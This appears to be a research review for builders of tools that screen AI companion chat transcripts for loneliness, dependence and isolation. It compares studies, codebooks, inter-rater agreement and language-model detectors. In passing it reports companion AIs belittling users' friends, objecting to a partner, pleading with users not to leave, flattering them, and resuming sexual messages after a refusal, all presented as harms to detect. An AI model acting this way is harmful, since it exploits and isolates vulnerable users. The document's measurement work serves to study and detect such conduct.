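Every group used a chatbot. On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and slightly less social, but the researchers point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The paper reports some small differences between conditions, such as slightly more loneliness among people assigned personal topics. However, the abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects from the conditions, so it would be unwise to rely on those differences.

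The results by amount of use are more consistent. The last column below compares people whose daily use differed by one standard deviation, after adjusting for their starting levels. The figures appear to be in points on each scale.

| Outcome | Scale | Range | Average at first measurement | Difference with more use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA, eight questions | 1–4 | 2.22 | +0.03 |
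| Social contact | Lubben, six questions | 0–5 | 3.23 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | Craving items from the Affective Dependence Scale, reworded for a chatbot | 1–5 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1–5 | 1.20 | +0.04 |

All four differences are statistically significant but very small. A difference of 0.05 in average contact is about 0.3 points on the 30-point Lubben scale, less than the change from gaining or losing one confidant. But a few people can change much more than the average. When Phang and colleagues divided the participants into ten groups by total use, the groups that used ChatGPT most had significant falls in contact and rises in dependence.

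Nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT heavily, so these figures can't show that use caused the changes. People who began with less social contact later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Adjusting for the starting score deals with part of this problem, but it doesn't account for changes after the start. For example, someone who loses a job in week two then has both more free time and fewer colleagues.

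Phang and colleagues also found that people who started with little social contact tended to have more later, while those who started with a lot tended to have less. They suggest this is regression to the mean, since people measured at an unusual moment will probably look more ordinary next time. Comparing a user's quietest fortnight with the one before it would show apparent withdrawal for the same reason.

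The trial also provides little evidence about committed companion users. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

### Which comes first

Loneliness may lead people to use AI companions, but using them may also make people lonelier, and both can be true of the same person. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested both directions by surveying adults in four English-speaking countries four times over a year. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four.

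People who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their social use felt more isolated four months after that. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first pattern appeared. The evidence that use worsens loneliness therefore depends on a single survey question, though the broader measure is more stable and may be slower to show harm. Breakups, relocations and other major events did not lead to more chatbot use, which is weak evidence against the common view that people turn to a companion after a sudden loss.

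A controlled experiment suggests that personal conversations with a chatbot can make people lonelier. Fortune (2026) reports that CESifo, a research network based in Munich, followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Researchers asked half of them to hold personal conversations with a chatbot, while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but reported feeling lonelier. People who seek out a companion, rather than being asked to use one, may react differently.

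*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use* cites *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) for the finding that companions relieve loneliness during the interaction. But a user can feel better every evening and still be lonelier by the end of the month, particularly if the chats replace something better, which might include texting a stranger. In *Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) found that texting a random person reduced loneliness more than talking to a chatbot.

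The two surveys that measured people's social networks seem to disagree about companion users. Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or disclosed more. In the Guangzhou survey, companionship users were less lonely than other people, especially if they had few human contacts. The adjusted difference in loneliness was 1.6 points for people with a Lubben score of 12 and 0.7 points for those with a score of 20.

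The comparison groups explain some of this. Zhang and colleagues compared Character.AI users with one another, while the Guangzhou study compared companionship users with people who used AI only for practical tasks or not at all. Age may also matter, since three-quarters of the Character.AI sample were 35 or younger. Both studies measured everything at one time. Unhappy people may seek companionship from Character.AI, and older people who don't find a chatbot comforting may stop using it. Stanford HAI announced the publication of Zhang and colleagues' study in *Nature Human Behaviour* under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, which a survey of this kind can't support.

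The most useful result for a screen is that, among the Guangzhou users, loneliness was linked to emotional dependence but not clearly to frequency of use. Each additional point on a five-point measure of dependence went with 0.75 more points of loneliness. The four dependence questions covered needing AI in order to calm down, being unsettled when it was unavailable, and struggling to stop. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and haven't validated them, but the result is another reason not to use hours of chatting as a stand-in for trouble.

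In an individual transcript, the order of events is the best clue to whether the user's isolation led to companion use or resulted from it. A widower who writes in his first week that he has hardly spoken to anyone since the funeral was isolated before he started using the companion. If a student mentions her flatmates often in October, starts skipping dinner with them to chat in November, and writes in January that they no longer invite her, it is much more likely that the companion displaced them. Most transcripts will contain neither kind of account, and the right label for those is "unknown".

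### Isolation and displacement

A controlling partner and a convenient one can leave someone with the same low Lubben score. A controlling partner isolates her by objecting to her friends and making visits difficult, and she may badly want to see the people she has lost. A convenient partner displaces friends because staying in is easier than going out. Nobody stops the user from seeing people, but after the user turns down enough invitations, friends stop inviting them.

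Isolation as a tactic appears in the companion's messages, when the AI belittles a user's friends or complains about time spent with them. Displacement appears, if at all, in what users write about their own choices, and it may occur even when the companion encourages contact with other people. In the four-week trial, Fang and colleagues' classifiers labeled 23% of ChatGPT's messages in the text condition as reminding users of the value of human connection and 15% as suggesting social activities, yet heavier users still reported less contact.

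A companion can also send isolating messages to a user who doesn't withdraw. One woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed kept seeing her boyfriend even though her companion objected to him. Her transcript would score high for isolating messages. A screen that added the companion's messages and the user's withdrawal into one "isolation" score could give her the same result as a user who has stopped seeing everyone, even though his companion keeps urging him to call his brother.

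In her case, the operator can correct the messages that discourage contact without deciding anything about her social life. For the man who has drifted away from people, the companion's messages may contain nothing to correct. Taking the companion away wouldn't bring his friends back, and if he was isolated to begin with, it might remove his only conversation.

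## Rewriting questionnaire items as codes for a transcript

People answer a questionnaire item by summing up months of experience in one response. A code is a defined behaviour that a reader can mark as present or absent in a transcript, and it has to work on messages that weren't written to answer a question. To turn an item into a code, the builder has to decide whose messages could show the behaviour, over what period, and which wording counts; replacing "my partner" with "the AI" isn't enough. If neither party's messages could show the behaviour, the builder has to drop the item.

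### From a question to a code

HARK's question about humiliation relies on a woman's report of what her partner did to her. In a companion chat, any insult is in the log, so a reader can look for it in the companion's turns even if the user never complains. Fear can show only in the user's turns. Whether the user sees friends can't be coded reliably from either party's messages, because it happens outside the chat.

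All four HARK questions begin "Within the last year", but a log may cover a single afternoon. The builder should choose a period, such as the last 90 days, and record how much of it the log covers alongside each result. Some behaviours matter only when they recur, so the codebook (the list of codes with their rules) must state how many times they have to occur to count.

The wording rule needs examples of what counts and what doesn't, and it has to specify who the statement must be about. "I'm scared of what he'll do" may refer to a husband. If so, the user may need urgent help, but the message isn't evidence about the companion.

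Sohal and colleagues made similar changes when they developed HARK from the older Abuse Assessment Screen. They removed a question about pregnancy so that the rest would suit any woman, and split a combined item on emotional and physical abuse in two. They also added the word "raped" to help women recall what had happened. Splitting items also helps someone reading a transcript, but memory cues don't, because nobody is answering the questions.

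The table applies the procedure to nine items. The dependency items on losing the connection and on emotional companionship come from *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), whose questionnaire is already worded for an AI. The dependency item on changing plans comes from the Emotional Dependence Questionnaire. The numbers of occasions are judgements that a builder would need to test.

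| Item | Whose turns | Occasions | Counts | Does not count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARK: humiliated or emotionally abused | Companion | Two or more days | Insulting or belittling the user | Disagreement, invited teasing, insults to a story character | Moved to companion |
| HARK: afraid of partner | User | One | Fear of what the companion will do or how it will react | Fear of losing it, fear of another person | Kept |
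| HARK: forced sexual activity | Companion | One | Sexual messages after the user has refused | Sexual messages the user wants | Moved to companion |
| HARK: kicked, hit or otherwise hurt | Neither | – | – | A slap described in a story | Dropped |
| Dependency: sad and anxious about losing the connection | User | Two or more weeks | Distress at losing the companion or being cut off from it | Annoyance at an outage | Kept |
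| Dependency: changes plans | User | Two | Giving up a particular plan in order to chat | Cancelling for another reason | Kept |
| Dependency: regards the AI as an emotional companion | User | – | – | Calling the AI a friend or partner | Dropped |
| Lubben: friends in regular contact | Neither | – | – | Mentioning or not mentioning friends | Dropped |
| Lubben: friends to confide in | User | Two | Writing that they have nobody else to confide in | Preferring the AI for one topic | Kept for "nobody" only |

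The new code for sexual messages after a refusal needs its own name, because calling these messages rape would be false. It covers cases like the Character.AI companion that apologised for its sexual remarks and then resumed them. The codes omit physical violence because a chatbot can only describe it. If a user writes that a human partner has hit them, the operator needs a separate way to respond.

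Rewriting HARK for a transcript keeps one of its four items as a code for the user's messages, turns two into codes for the companion's messages, and drops one. The result is a different instrument, so HARK's published accuracy and cut-off don't apply to it.

The code for having nobody to confide in is a better record of how lonely a user feels than of how many confidants they have. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study wrote that venting to an AI made her sad because it felt as if she had no one else, though she had a boyfriend at the time, whom she feared losing. An interviewer using the Lubben scale would have asked how many people she could confide in, and she might have said two.

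Reverse-worded items are a poor source of codes. The questionnaire in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* includes a statement that being unable to continue with the AI would cause no distress. Respondents can agree or disagree with that, but few users would write it unprompted. Items that require a self-diagnosis, such as being "deeply emotionally dependent", have a similar problem. A builder has to replace them with statements a dependent person might write.

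### What observers of couples do

Many psychologists who study couples use questionnaires but also film conversations and have trained observers label them. The best-known scheme is the Specific Affect Coding System, or SPAFF, which John Gottman and L. J. Krokoff introduced in 1989 to separate emotions that earlier schemes had grouped together as negative. The version in *Applying affect coding and dynamical systems mathematical modeling* has 12 negative codes, such as contempt and whining, seven positive ones and one for neutral behaviour. That study applied them second by second to a therapist and his client, so the method isn't limited to couples.

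*The Observation of Specific Affect in Marital Interactions* (Johnson, 2002) tested an early version on 172 newlywed couples from Los Angeles. Each couple spent ten minutes on a problem the husband had chosen and ten on one the wife had chosen. An observer watched each recording once without coding, then once for each spouse, assigning one label to each five-second interval.

Observer coding is a better model for a companion screen than a self-report questionnaire. Observers work from what both parties did, in order, and don't depend on either one's memory or insight. Short samples can also be informative. In *Reading Others' Emotions*, untrained judges rated 47 marital discussions, and their pooled ratings were linked to the stability of the marriages five years later. However, the sample is small, and a link across a group doesn't mean that anyone could predict whether one couple would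 stay together.

SPAFF's own codes don't transfer well to transcripts because they depend on faces and voices. Lougheed and Hollenstein (2014), in *Specific Affect Coding System Manual*, tell coders to go mainly by the emotion a person displays, though some codes rely more on words. Johnson's observers watched the first time partly so that they could ignore the content afterwards. In a text chat, coders have almost nothing but the content, and "fine, whatever you want" could express contempt or agreement. Losing faces and voices may matter less than this suggests, since the two raters in *Dyadic Coping and Its Underlying Neuroendocrine Mechanisms* agreed better on verbal behaviour than on non-verbal behaviour.

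Johnson asked every couple to discuss a real disagreement, so they all had an occasion for contempt, and its absence was informative, much as "never" is on a questionnaire. Companion users have no such shared task. The nearest substitute is an event that comes up in many chats, such as a goodbye, a refusal or a mention of a friend. A reader can record how the companion responded each time and leave out conversations where the event never occurred. This works better for the companion's behaviour than for the user's, because a user can be dependent without any event in the chat revealing it.

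Observers can also misjudge what a behaviour means for the relationship. Johnson reports that Gottman and Krokoff found wives' anger went with lower satisfaction at the time, but their anger and contempt predicted rising satisfaction later. Johnson suspects a statistical artefact, but an alarming message is still only a possible warning sign until someone checks what happened afterwards. Someone reading a chat also can't see whether the user slept or went to work. Questionnaires remain the better source of questions about those things, and of ideas about which behaviour to look for.

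### Fourteen behaviours and 35 harms

Nguyen and colleagues' Taxonomy of Relational Risks is the closest thing to an observational codebook for AI companion users. It separates how people rely on an AI from what happens to them as a result.

For the reliance codes, the researchers searched Google Scholar in February 2026 and found about 600 candidate papers. They screened 417, read 102 in full and kept 44. They excluded preprints and papers that described no observable behaviour. Then they grouped the behaviours, merged those that overlapped, and worked through borderline cases until they agreed on 14 codes. When a paper described an inner state, they looked for something a user might write because of it. A separate search on harm in human and human-AI relationships produced 69 papers and 35 codes.

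The transcripts came from an earlier survey of 303 Character.AI and Replika users, 167 of whom agreed to donate their chats. Excluding 37 people who sent only screenshots left 155 transcripts. Removing transcripts that were entirely role-play left 114, from 110 adults aged 18 to 76.

| Behaviour by the user | Instances | Conversations (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares private life | 608 | 35 |
| Treats the AI as a genuine companion | 457 | 58 |
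| Trusts its personal advice | 201 | 22 |
| Depends on it for emotional support | 178 | 16 |
| Defers to it on emotional judgements | 87 | 13 |
| Is upset when it steps out of its role | 42 | 8 |
| Takes on a mood from it | 32 | 9 |
| Is distressed about losing it or about its changing | 27 | 2 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 26 | 3 |
| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 24 | 6 |
| Claims it is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 5 |
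| Feels less alone because of it | 7 | 4 |
| Has less need to talk to others | 5 | 5 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 1 |

Of 12,726 user turns, 1,243 (9.8%) contained at least one of these behaviours. Five conversations accounted for 61% of those turns, so the instance counts mainly reflect a few people who wrote a great deal. The number of conversations containing a behaviour is a better measure of how widespread it is. For example, distress about losing the companion occurred 27 times, but in only two conversations.

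Of the 35 harms, 20 affect the individual, 10 affect a particular relationship and 5 affect wider social life. Annotators could record a harm only if the chat linked it to the AI. For example, if someone told a companion about their grief for a parent, the grief didn't count. Annotators never recorded 13 of the harms, including depression, social exclusion and isolation, though isolation would rarely show in a chat log.

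The behaviour code "emotional dependence" and the harm code "dependency" overlap, because both definitions cover relying on the AI for support. The harm definition adds that the reliance becomes a problem when it is excessive or reduces autonomy, but annotators could still give both codes to the same kind of message. A test of whether the behaviours are associated with harm should therefore leave dependency out of the harms, since it would otherwise partly compare two codes for nearly the same thing.

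### Anthropic's severity levels

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated whole conversations instead of marking behaviours. Most of the team work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, or at the University of Toronto. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for cases in which the AI might lead people to false beliefs or to choices that don't fit their own values. They treated attachment and reliance as conditions that may make these outcomes more likely, not as harms in themselves. A prompted language model rated each conversation on a four-level scale for attachment and another for reliance.

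| Level | Attachment | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Appreciates the help and keeps to the task | Uses the AI as one resource among many |
| Mild | Enjoys the chats and may call the AI a friend | Checks with it habitually and feels uneasy without it, but copes |
| Moderate | Wants this AI in particular, or prefers it to people for emotional needs | Has difficulty functioning without it and takes most problems to it first |
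| Severe | Can't separate their identity or self-worth from it | Can't function without it and turns down other help |

The exclusions are the most useful part for a builder. Sharing trauma, health worries or money troubles doesn't count as attachment, however personal the details. Nor does feeling understood once, valuing the AI as an intellectual partner, or turning to it in a crisis. The instructions tell the model to judge the user's stance towards the AI rather than the topic. For reliance, the central question is "What happens when the AI is unavailable?" Long conversations, frequent sessions, gratitude, affectionate language and role-play don't count.

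Some of the examples don't fit these rules. One user with chronic anxiety talks to the AI three or four times a week but also has a therapist and a supportive partner. When the AI is unavailable, the user manages with breathing exercises or a text to the partner, though it's harder. The schema calls this moderate reliance, yet under its own guidelines, keeping other support suggests a lower level. The four examples of no reliance are the same as those for a separate scale of vulnerability, and none describes how the person copes without the AI. Anyone who reuses the prompt should replace them, since the examples are likely to affect a language model's coding as much as the definitions do.

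### Should confiding in an AI count?

The two codebooks differ most on personal disclosure. Nguyen and colleagues count it as a behaviour relevant to overreliance, and it is their most frequent code. Sharma and colleagues rule it out as evidence of either attachment or reliance. The table applies both sets of definitions to the same statements.

| What the user writes | Taxonomy of Relational Risks | Anthropic's attachment level |
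|---|---|---|
| Their parents' fighting has been hard on them | Shares private life | None |
| Once, that the AI sees them as nobody else does | Claims it is uniquely understanding | None |
| They have started to think of the AI as a friend | Genuine companion | Mild |
| They would rather tell the AI about a problem than their friends, who don't understand as well | Claims it is uniquely understanding | Moderate |
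| They are in love with the AI and feel rejected when it is less warm | Genuine companion, emotional dependence | Severe |

Counting disclosure would produce many false alarms. Codes other than disclosure and genuine companionship were applied only 646 times, so at least 597 of the 1,243 coded turns (48%) contained nothing but those two. If a screen flagged every coded turn, about half or more of its flags would be for people telling a chatbot about their day or being friendly to it. It would also flag people more often when they had something painful to talk about, so a widow could score higher than a contented user just because she had more to confide.

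Nguyen and colleagues write that disclosure isn't harmful in itself, and they advise against adding the behaviours into one score. A builder who uses the list of 14 behaviours but ignores these warnings will end up with a screen that measures openness.

Excluding disclosure also has a drawback, because some users confide only in the companion and their disclosure may be the first visible sign of over-attachment. A sensible compromise is to record disclosure without scoring it. What people confide often shows whether they have friends, what happened at work and when the trouble began, and a reader needs this context to judge the other codes.

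Anthropic's schema can also produce false alarms because it lists declarations of love and treating the AI as a romantic partner under severe attachment. The same passage mentions self-worth that depends on the relationship, so a strict reader might require both, but a looser one would give the highest level to anyone who writes "I love you". This may seldom matter on a general assistant, but on Replika, where romance is a normal use of the product, it could put a large share of satisfied customers at the top of the scale. Expressions of love should count no more than disclosure does unless the user also describes harm from the bond, such as distress, lost sleep or abandoned plans.

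### One message or the whole relationship

Nguyen and colleagues coded single turns, reading the surrounding chat for context. This makes each decision easy to check against a specific message, but it works badly for behaviour that exists only as a pattern. For example, their definition of compulsive return requires someone to keep coming back despite trying to stop or knowing the consequences. They found it once, and note that such codes need evidence from across sessions.

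Sharma and colleagues rated one conversation at a time because privacy restrictions kept them from linking a user's chats. Their model must infer any longer pattern from remarks such as "I keep coming back" or from one very intense statement. Yet some of their examples describe repeated use over three to six months, which a single transcript would reveal only if the user mentioned it. The schema also raises severity with density, and one sign in every five to ten messages counts as high. Under that rule, asking for recipes between pleas for reassurance lowers a user's severity rating.

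An operator that can lawfully read the full history should mark behaviours message by message and then judge the relationship as a whole. It should count the days or weeks on which a behaviour occurred, because 20 desperate messages in one night are different from one a week for 20 weeks. Reading the full history is more intrusive, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that the monitoring could become surveillance.

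### Presence or severity

A yes/no code treats "I'd miss you" and "I can't get through the day without you" alike. Severity levels distinguish them, but Anthropic's levels combine frequency, wording, the stakes of the topic and the loss of other support. Two users can therefore both be rated "moderate" for unrelated reasons, and someone deciding how to help them would want to know those reasons.

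Couples researchers have tried several solutions. *Affective Behavior in Parent Couples Undergoing Couple Therapy* uses a fixed ranking that scores negative behaviours from 6 (criticism) to 12 (belligerence). This is easy to apply, but it gives mild and extreme belligerence the same score. Anyone who adds up the scores also assumes that one belligerent remark is as bad as two criticisms.

Johnson compared coding whether an emotion was present with rating its intensity. Observers used SPAFF and also rated eight emotional behaviours every 30 seconds on a five-point scale from "none" to "extreme". SPAFF allowed only one label per moment, so observers had to code a wife who was angry and contemptuous at once as one or the other, and the labels couldn't show whether the two belonged together. The ratings could record both. A factor analysis of the ratings grouped anger with contempt and humour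 with affection, while sadness and anxiety each formed a separate group. Researchers had treated anger and contempt as different codes, but the two may have been measuring much the same thing.

Codes for companion conversations could easily have the same fault. Calling the AI irreplaceable, being distressed about losing it and making it part of one's identity may all be signs of one condition, which a total score would then count three times. The builder should therefore allow several codes per message, as Nguyen and colleagues did, and later check which codes occur together.

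Rare behaviours will remain a problem under either approach. Even when Johnson asked couples to discuss a sore point, husbands showed contempt in fewer than one of the 120 five-second units on average. A code for such a rare behaviour can only record whether it is present, because there are too few cases to distinguish levels. Severity is more useful when judged across the whole relationship, once for dependency and once for withdrawal, with the supporting messages attached.

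### Separate scores for user and companion

All 14 behaviours in the taxonomy are the user's. If a companion begs the user not to leave and the user calmly logs off, the conversation scores zero. Anthropic's attachment and reliance scales also rate only the user. The companion's demands, threats, isolating remarks and pressure at goodbyes therefore need a separate list of codes.

Researchers who observe couples routinely code each partner separately. *Do Conflict Resolution and Recovery Predict the Survival of Adolescents' Romantic Relationships?* did this, producing two records on the same timeline, which lets researchers see which partner started a behavior. According to *Dating Aggression and Observed Behaviors in a Nonconflictual Situation*, partners in aggressive couples tend to answer hostility with hostility and take longer to stop, a pattern that a single total for each couple would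 hide.

The order of messages matters at least as much with a companion, which writes most of the text. One woman in Nguyen and colleagues' study told her AI partner that she felt guilty for not making more time for it, after it had expressed continuous support and admiration for her. Her message looks like a sign of dependency that arose in her if it is read alone, but it may be partly a response to the companion's flattery, which the operator would need to fix. A reader should record the codes for both messages in order, without adding them together.

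### A rule for role-play

Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 role-play transcripts, about a quarter of their collection, in which users took on invented characters, narrated in the third person or voiced other people in a plot. Removing them makes sense because a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's own. But sorting by whole transcripts removes some sincere statements and keeps some role-play.

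Some fiction remained in the coded material. Annotators found harm in 12 conversations, one of which is about a fictional breakup with an "ex" called Jennifer. The code for genuine companionship excludes clearly bounded role-play, but the researchers illustrate it with a user who asked the AI for a story about its "life as a spy".

Removing whole transcripts may also discard real problems. Escapist role-play is one of the three patterns of compulsive use that Shen and colleagues found in Reddit posts, and a screen that skips role-play would miss it. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) distinguishes several motives among Character.AI users, including writing fiction and seeking emotional support. But its codebook was made for posts in which users explain themselves. A chat log seldom contains an explanation, and the same scene could serve either purpose.

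A single message can also mix fiction with real feeling. In Nguyen and colleagues' data, one companion regularly made imaginary tea for a user, who wrote during these scenes, probably sincerely, about how exhausted she was by feeling bad.

A builder should therefore apply the rule to passages, not transcripts:

- Mark each passage as in the story, outside it or unclear. Third-person narration and invented names suggest a story, but described gestures such as a hug don't settle it.
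- Don't score a user's statements in character. Do score what they write outside the story, even if it is one line in a thousand, such as a remark that they have been up until four again.
- Score the companion's threats or sexual messages within a story if they continue after the user has stepped out of it to object, or if they refer to the user's real life.
- Report results with and without the unclear passages. If the difference is large, the screen is mostly measuring how its readers interpret fiction.

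## Labelling transcripts and testing a classifier

A classifier's test score measures how often its labels match the human labels on the test transcripts. If the people who labelled the transcripts were careless or disagreed about what a code meant, a high score shows only that the classifier has reproduced their mistakes. The builder therefore has to collect and check human labels before testing any model.

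### Who should label

Most codes don't need a clinician, because any careful reader can tell whether a companion insulted a user or whether a user skipped a dinner to chat. The five readers in Nguyen and colleagues' study were co-authors from computer science and communication, which is a reasonable choice for such codes. But people who helped write a codebook know what they meant by it. Readers working from the text alone would probably agree with each other less, so at least one reader should be someone who didn't help write it.

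Subtle control is harder to recognise, so relevant experience helps. In *Same violence, different answer*, Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) tested how chatbots reply to a woman whose boyfriend wants to track her phone. Native speakers with experience of gender-based violence checked the coding. Clinicians are most useful for judging severity across a whole relationship to decide whether someone needs help.

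Only users can settle some questions, such as whether they were joking or speaking as a character, but they are less reliable on whether they have become dependent. Phang and colleagues compared their classifiers' results with survey answers from about 400 ChatGPT users. The classifiers flagged more of the conversations of users who considered ChatGPT a friend. This suggests the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, though not necessarily over-attachment. A builder should keep users' answers out of the labels so that those answers can later serve as an independent check.

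One reader per transcript is too few, because nobody can tell a hard case from a careless reading. Nguyen and colleagues used three to five, depending on who was available. The team first practised twice on five transcripts that contained many codes, discussing their disagreements after each round. Then each reader coded alone, reviewed everyone's combined labels, and accepted or disputed them. The researchers kept the codes that a majority supported.

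They calculated agreement before the readers saw each other's labels, which is the right order because people tend to adopt their colleagues' views. A builder should also store each reader's vote. If two of five readers see fear in a message, the majority label is "absent", but that message deserves more attention than one in which no reader saw fear.

### Why 95% agreement can be poor

In a made-up example, two readers check the same 1,000 messages for fear of the companion. Each marks 30 messages, but they have only five in common.

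| | Reader B marks fear | Reader B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A marks fear | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Reader A does not | 25 | 945 | 970 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The readers agree on 950 messages, or 95%, but on only five of the 55 that at least one of them marked. Someone who marked nothing would agree with reader A 97% of the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the readers' disagreement with what they would produce by marking messages at random at the same rate:

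alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The readers disagreed on 5% of messages. If each had marked 3% at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore about 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones.

The median alpha in Nguyen and colleagues' study was 0.76 overall, 0.73 for the users' behaviours and 0.78 for the harms. Among the 14 behaviours, only deferring to the AI on emotional judgements and feeling less alone reached 0.80. Having less need to talk to others (0.663) fell just short of Krippendorff's lower limit. Agreement was lowest for feeling hurt after a conflict with the AI (0.583) and returning to it compulsively (0.531), the only codes below the researchers' own, looser standard of 0.60.

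The median may somewhat overstate agreement because it leaves out 13 harm codes that never won a majority. If one reader marked "isolation" and the others didn't, that disagreement isn't counted. The study's raw agreement on compulsive return was only 56.2%, even though readers confirmed just one case and must have agreed that it was absent from nearly all the other messages. That percentage presumably covers only a selection of turns, so it isn't comparable with the 95% in the example.

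Clinicians also disagree when they rate model replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in conversations about serious mental health problems, suicide and emotional reliance. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. OpenAI gives no figure corrected for chance agreement, and the correction could be large. If half the replies were desirable, the chance-corrected agreement would be roughly 0.42 to 0.54. If 80% were desirable, it would be roughly 0.09 to 0.28.

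These clinicians were also judging the model's reply, not the user's state. Two psychiatrists could agree that a reply was too clingy but disagree about whether the user was dependent, so a builder who wants clinicians to label over-attachment will have to measure how well they agree on that label.

### One detector for each code

Nguyen and colleagues built a separate detector for each of their 14 behaviours. Each detector prompts a language model to answer one yes/no question about one message. The prompt includes a definition of the behaviour, how it differs from similar behaviours, decision rules, and the message with up to five messages before it and five after. A builder can correct one prompt without changing the other 13.

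The team ran three open models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) on local machines because the chats were too private to send to an outside company. They tested each model with no worked examples, with seven random examples, and with seven examples on which the human readers had agreed most, each time with and without step-by-step reasoning. Adding a majority vote of the three models brought the total to 24 versions of every detector.

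The worked examples always came from other users. Otherwise, a model could learn one person's favourite phrases and appear to have learned the behaviour.

The test sets contained four negative messages for every positive one. Half the negatives showed a different behaviour from the list, which made the test harder, and the other half showed none of them. Most of these behaviours are much rarer in real chats than in the test sets, so a larger share of flags would be wrong in real chats.

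Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision". They often combine the two in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "yes" answers and the F1 for "no" answers. A detector passed if its F1 was at least 0.70 and its macro-F1 was at least 0.80. The table gives the best version of the detector for nine of the behaviours.

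| Behaviour by the user | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the AI is uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Is distressed about losing it or about its changing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Defers to it on emotional judgements | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Shares private life | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Depends on it for emotional support | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Is hurt after a conflict with it | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
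| Treats it as a genuine companion | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Has less need to talk to others | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Twelve of the 14 behaviours had a detector that passed, but only one of the 24 versions had to pass for each behaviour, and the researchers chose the best version using the same messages that produced its score. Typical results were lower. Versions without reasoning had an average F1 of 0.718 for the five most common behaviours and 0.546 for the rest. As with the Madrid screen for phones and email, the chosen version needs testing on new people.

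No prompting method was best for everything. Random examples raised Gemma's F1 for making the AI part of one's identity from 0.61 to 0.83, but lowered it for taking on a mood from the AI from 0.83 to 0.77. Examples the readers agreed on did slightly worse on average than random ones, perhaps because clear-cut cases give a model little information about borderline ones. Reasoning barely helped, raising Gemma's average from 0.827 to 0.837.

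### The two behaviours no detector found

None of the 24 versions of the detector identified any cases of users having less need to talk to others, or of compulsive return. The best macro-F1 for both was 0.444, the same score as a detector that always answers "no". With four negatives to each positive, always answering "no" gives an F1 of 0.89 for "no" and 0 for "yes", which average 0.444. It also classifies 80% of the messages correctly.

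The two detectors that failed, for compulsive return and for having less need to talk to others, are the ones that matter most for a screen modelled on clinical practice. A clinician who suspected over-attachment would want to know early on whether the person can stop and whether they still want to see other people. Compulsive return is the only one of the 14 codes that captures failed attempts to stop, and having less need to talk to others is the closest to social withdrawal. A screen made from the 12 successful detectors would cover in detail how users talk to their companions, but it would not show whether they can stop or still want to see other people.

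The human readers had confirmed only six cases across the two behaviours, so the failures don't prove that language models can't recognise them. More cases wouldn't be enough for compulsive return, because the pattern runs across sessions and each detector receives at most 11 messages. The detector would also need the dates of earlier sessions and anything the user had previously written about stopping.

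For the other behaviour, a builder needs more real examples. They could search a larger collection of donated chats for any mention of friends or family and have people label those passages. The definitions of both codes may need work first, since they were among the three on which human readers agreed least.

### Three other designs

Sharma and colleagues used two Claude models in sequence to rate whole conversations. Phang and colleagues' EmoClassifiers detect emotional cues in ChatGPT conversations. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes an evaluator that checks for parasocial relationships, meaning one-sided attachments, while a chat is under way.

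| System | What it labels | How its builders tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two-stage pipeline | Severity of a whole conversation on seven scales | One person labelled 50 conversations | 74% exact matches, 96% within one level |
| EmoClassifiers | 25 cues in conversations, messages and exchanges | A small internal set, plus the survey comparison | No accuracy figures |
| Parasocial-cue evaluator | Whether the chat so far shows a parasocial relationship | Claude wrote 30 dialogues | All 30 correct when five votes had to agree |

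Anthropic's pipeline first uses the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 to discard conversations that seem irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rates the rest, which came to 110,233 of about 1.5 million conversations. This saves a lot of money, but any relevant conversation that Haiku discards goes unrated. In a check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded 12% of those that the full classifiers rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. That check compared models only with each other, so it couldn't detect cases that both stages missed.

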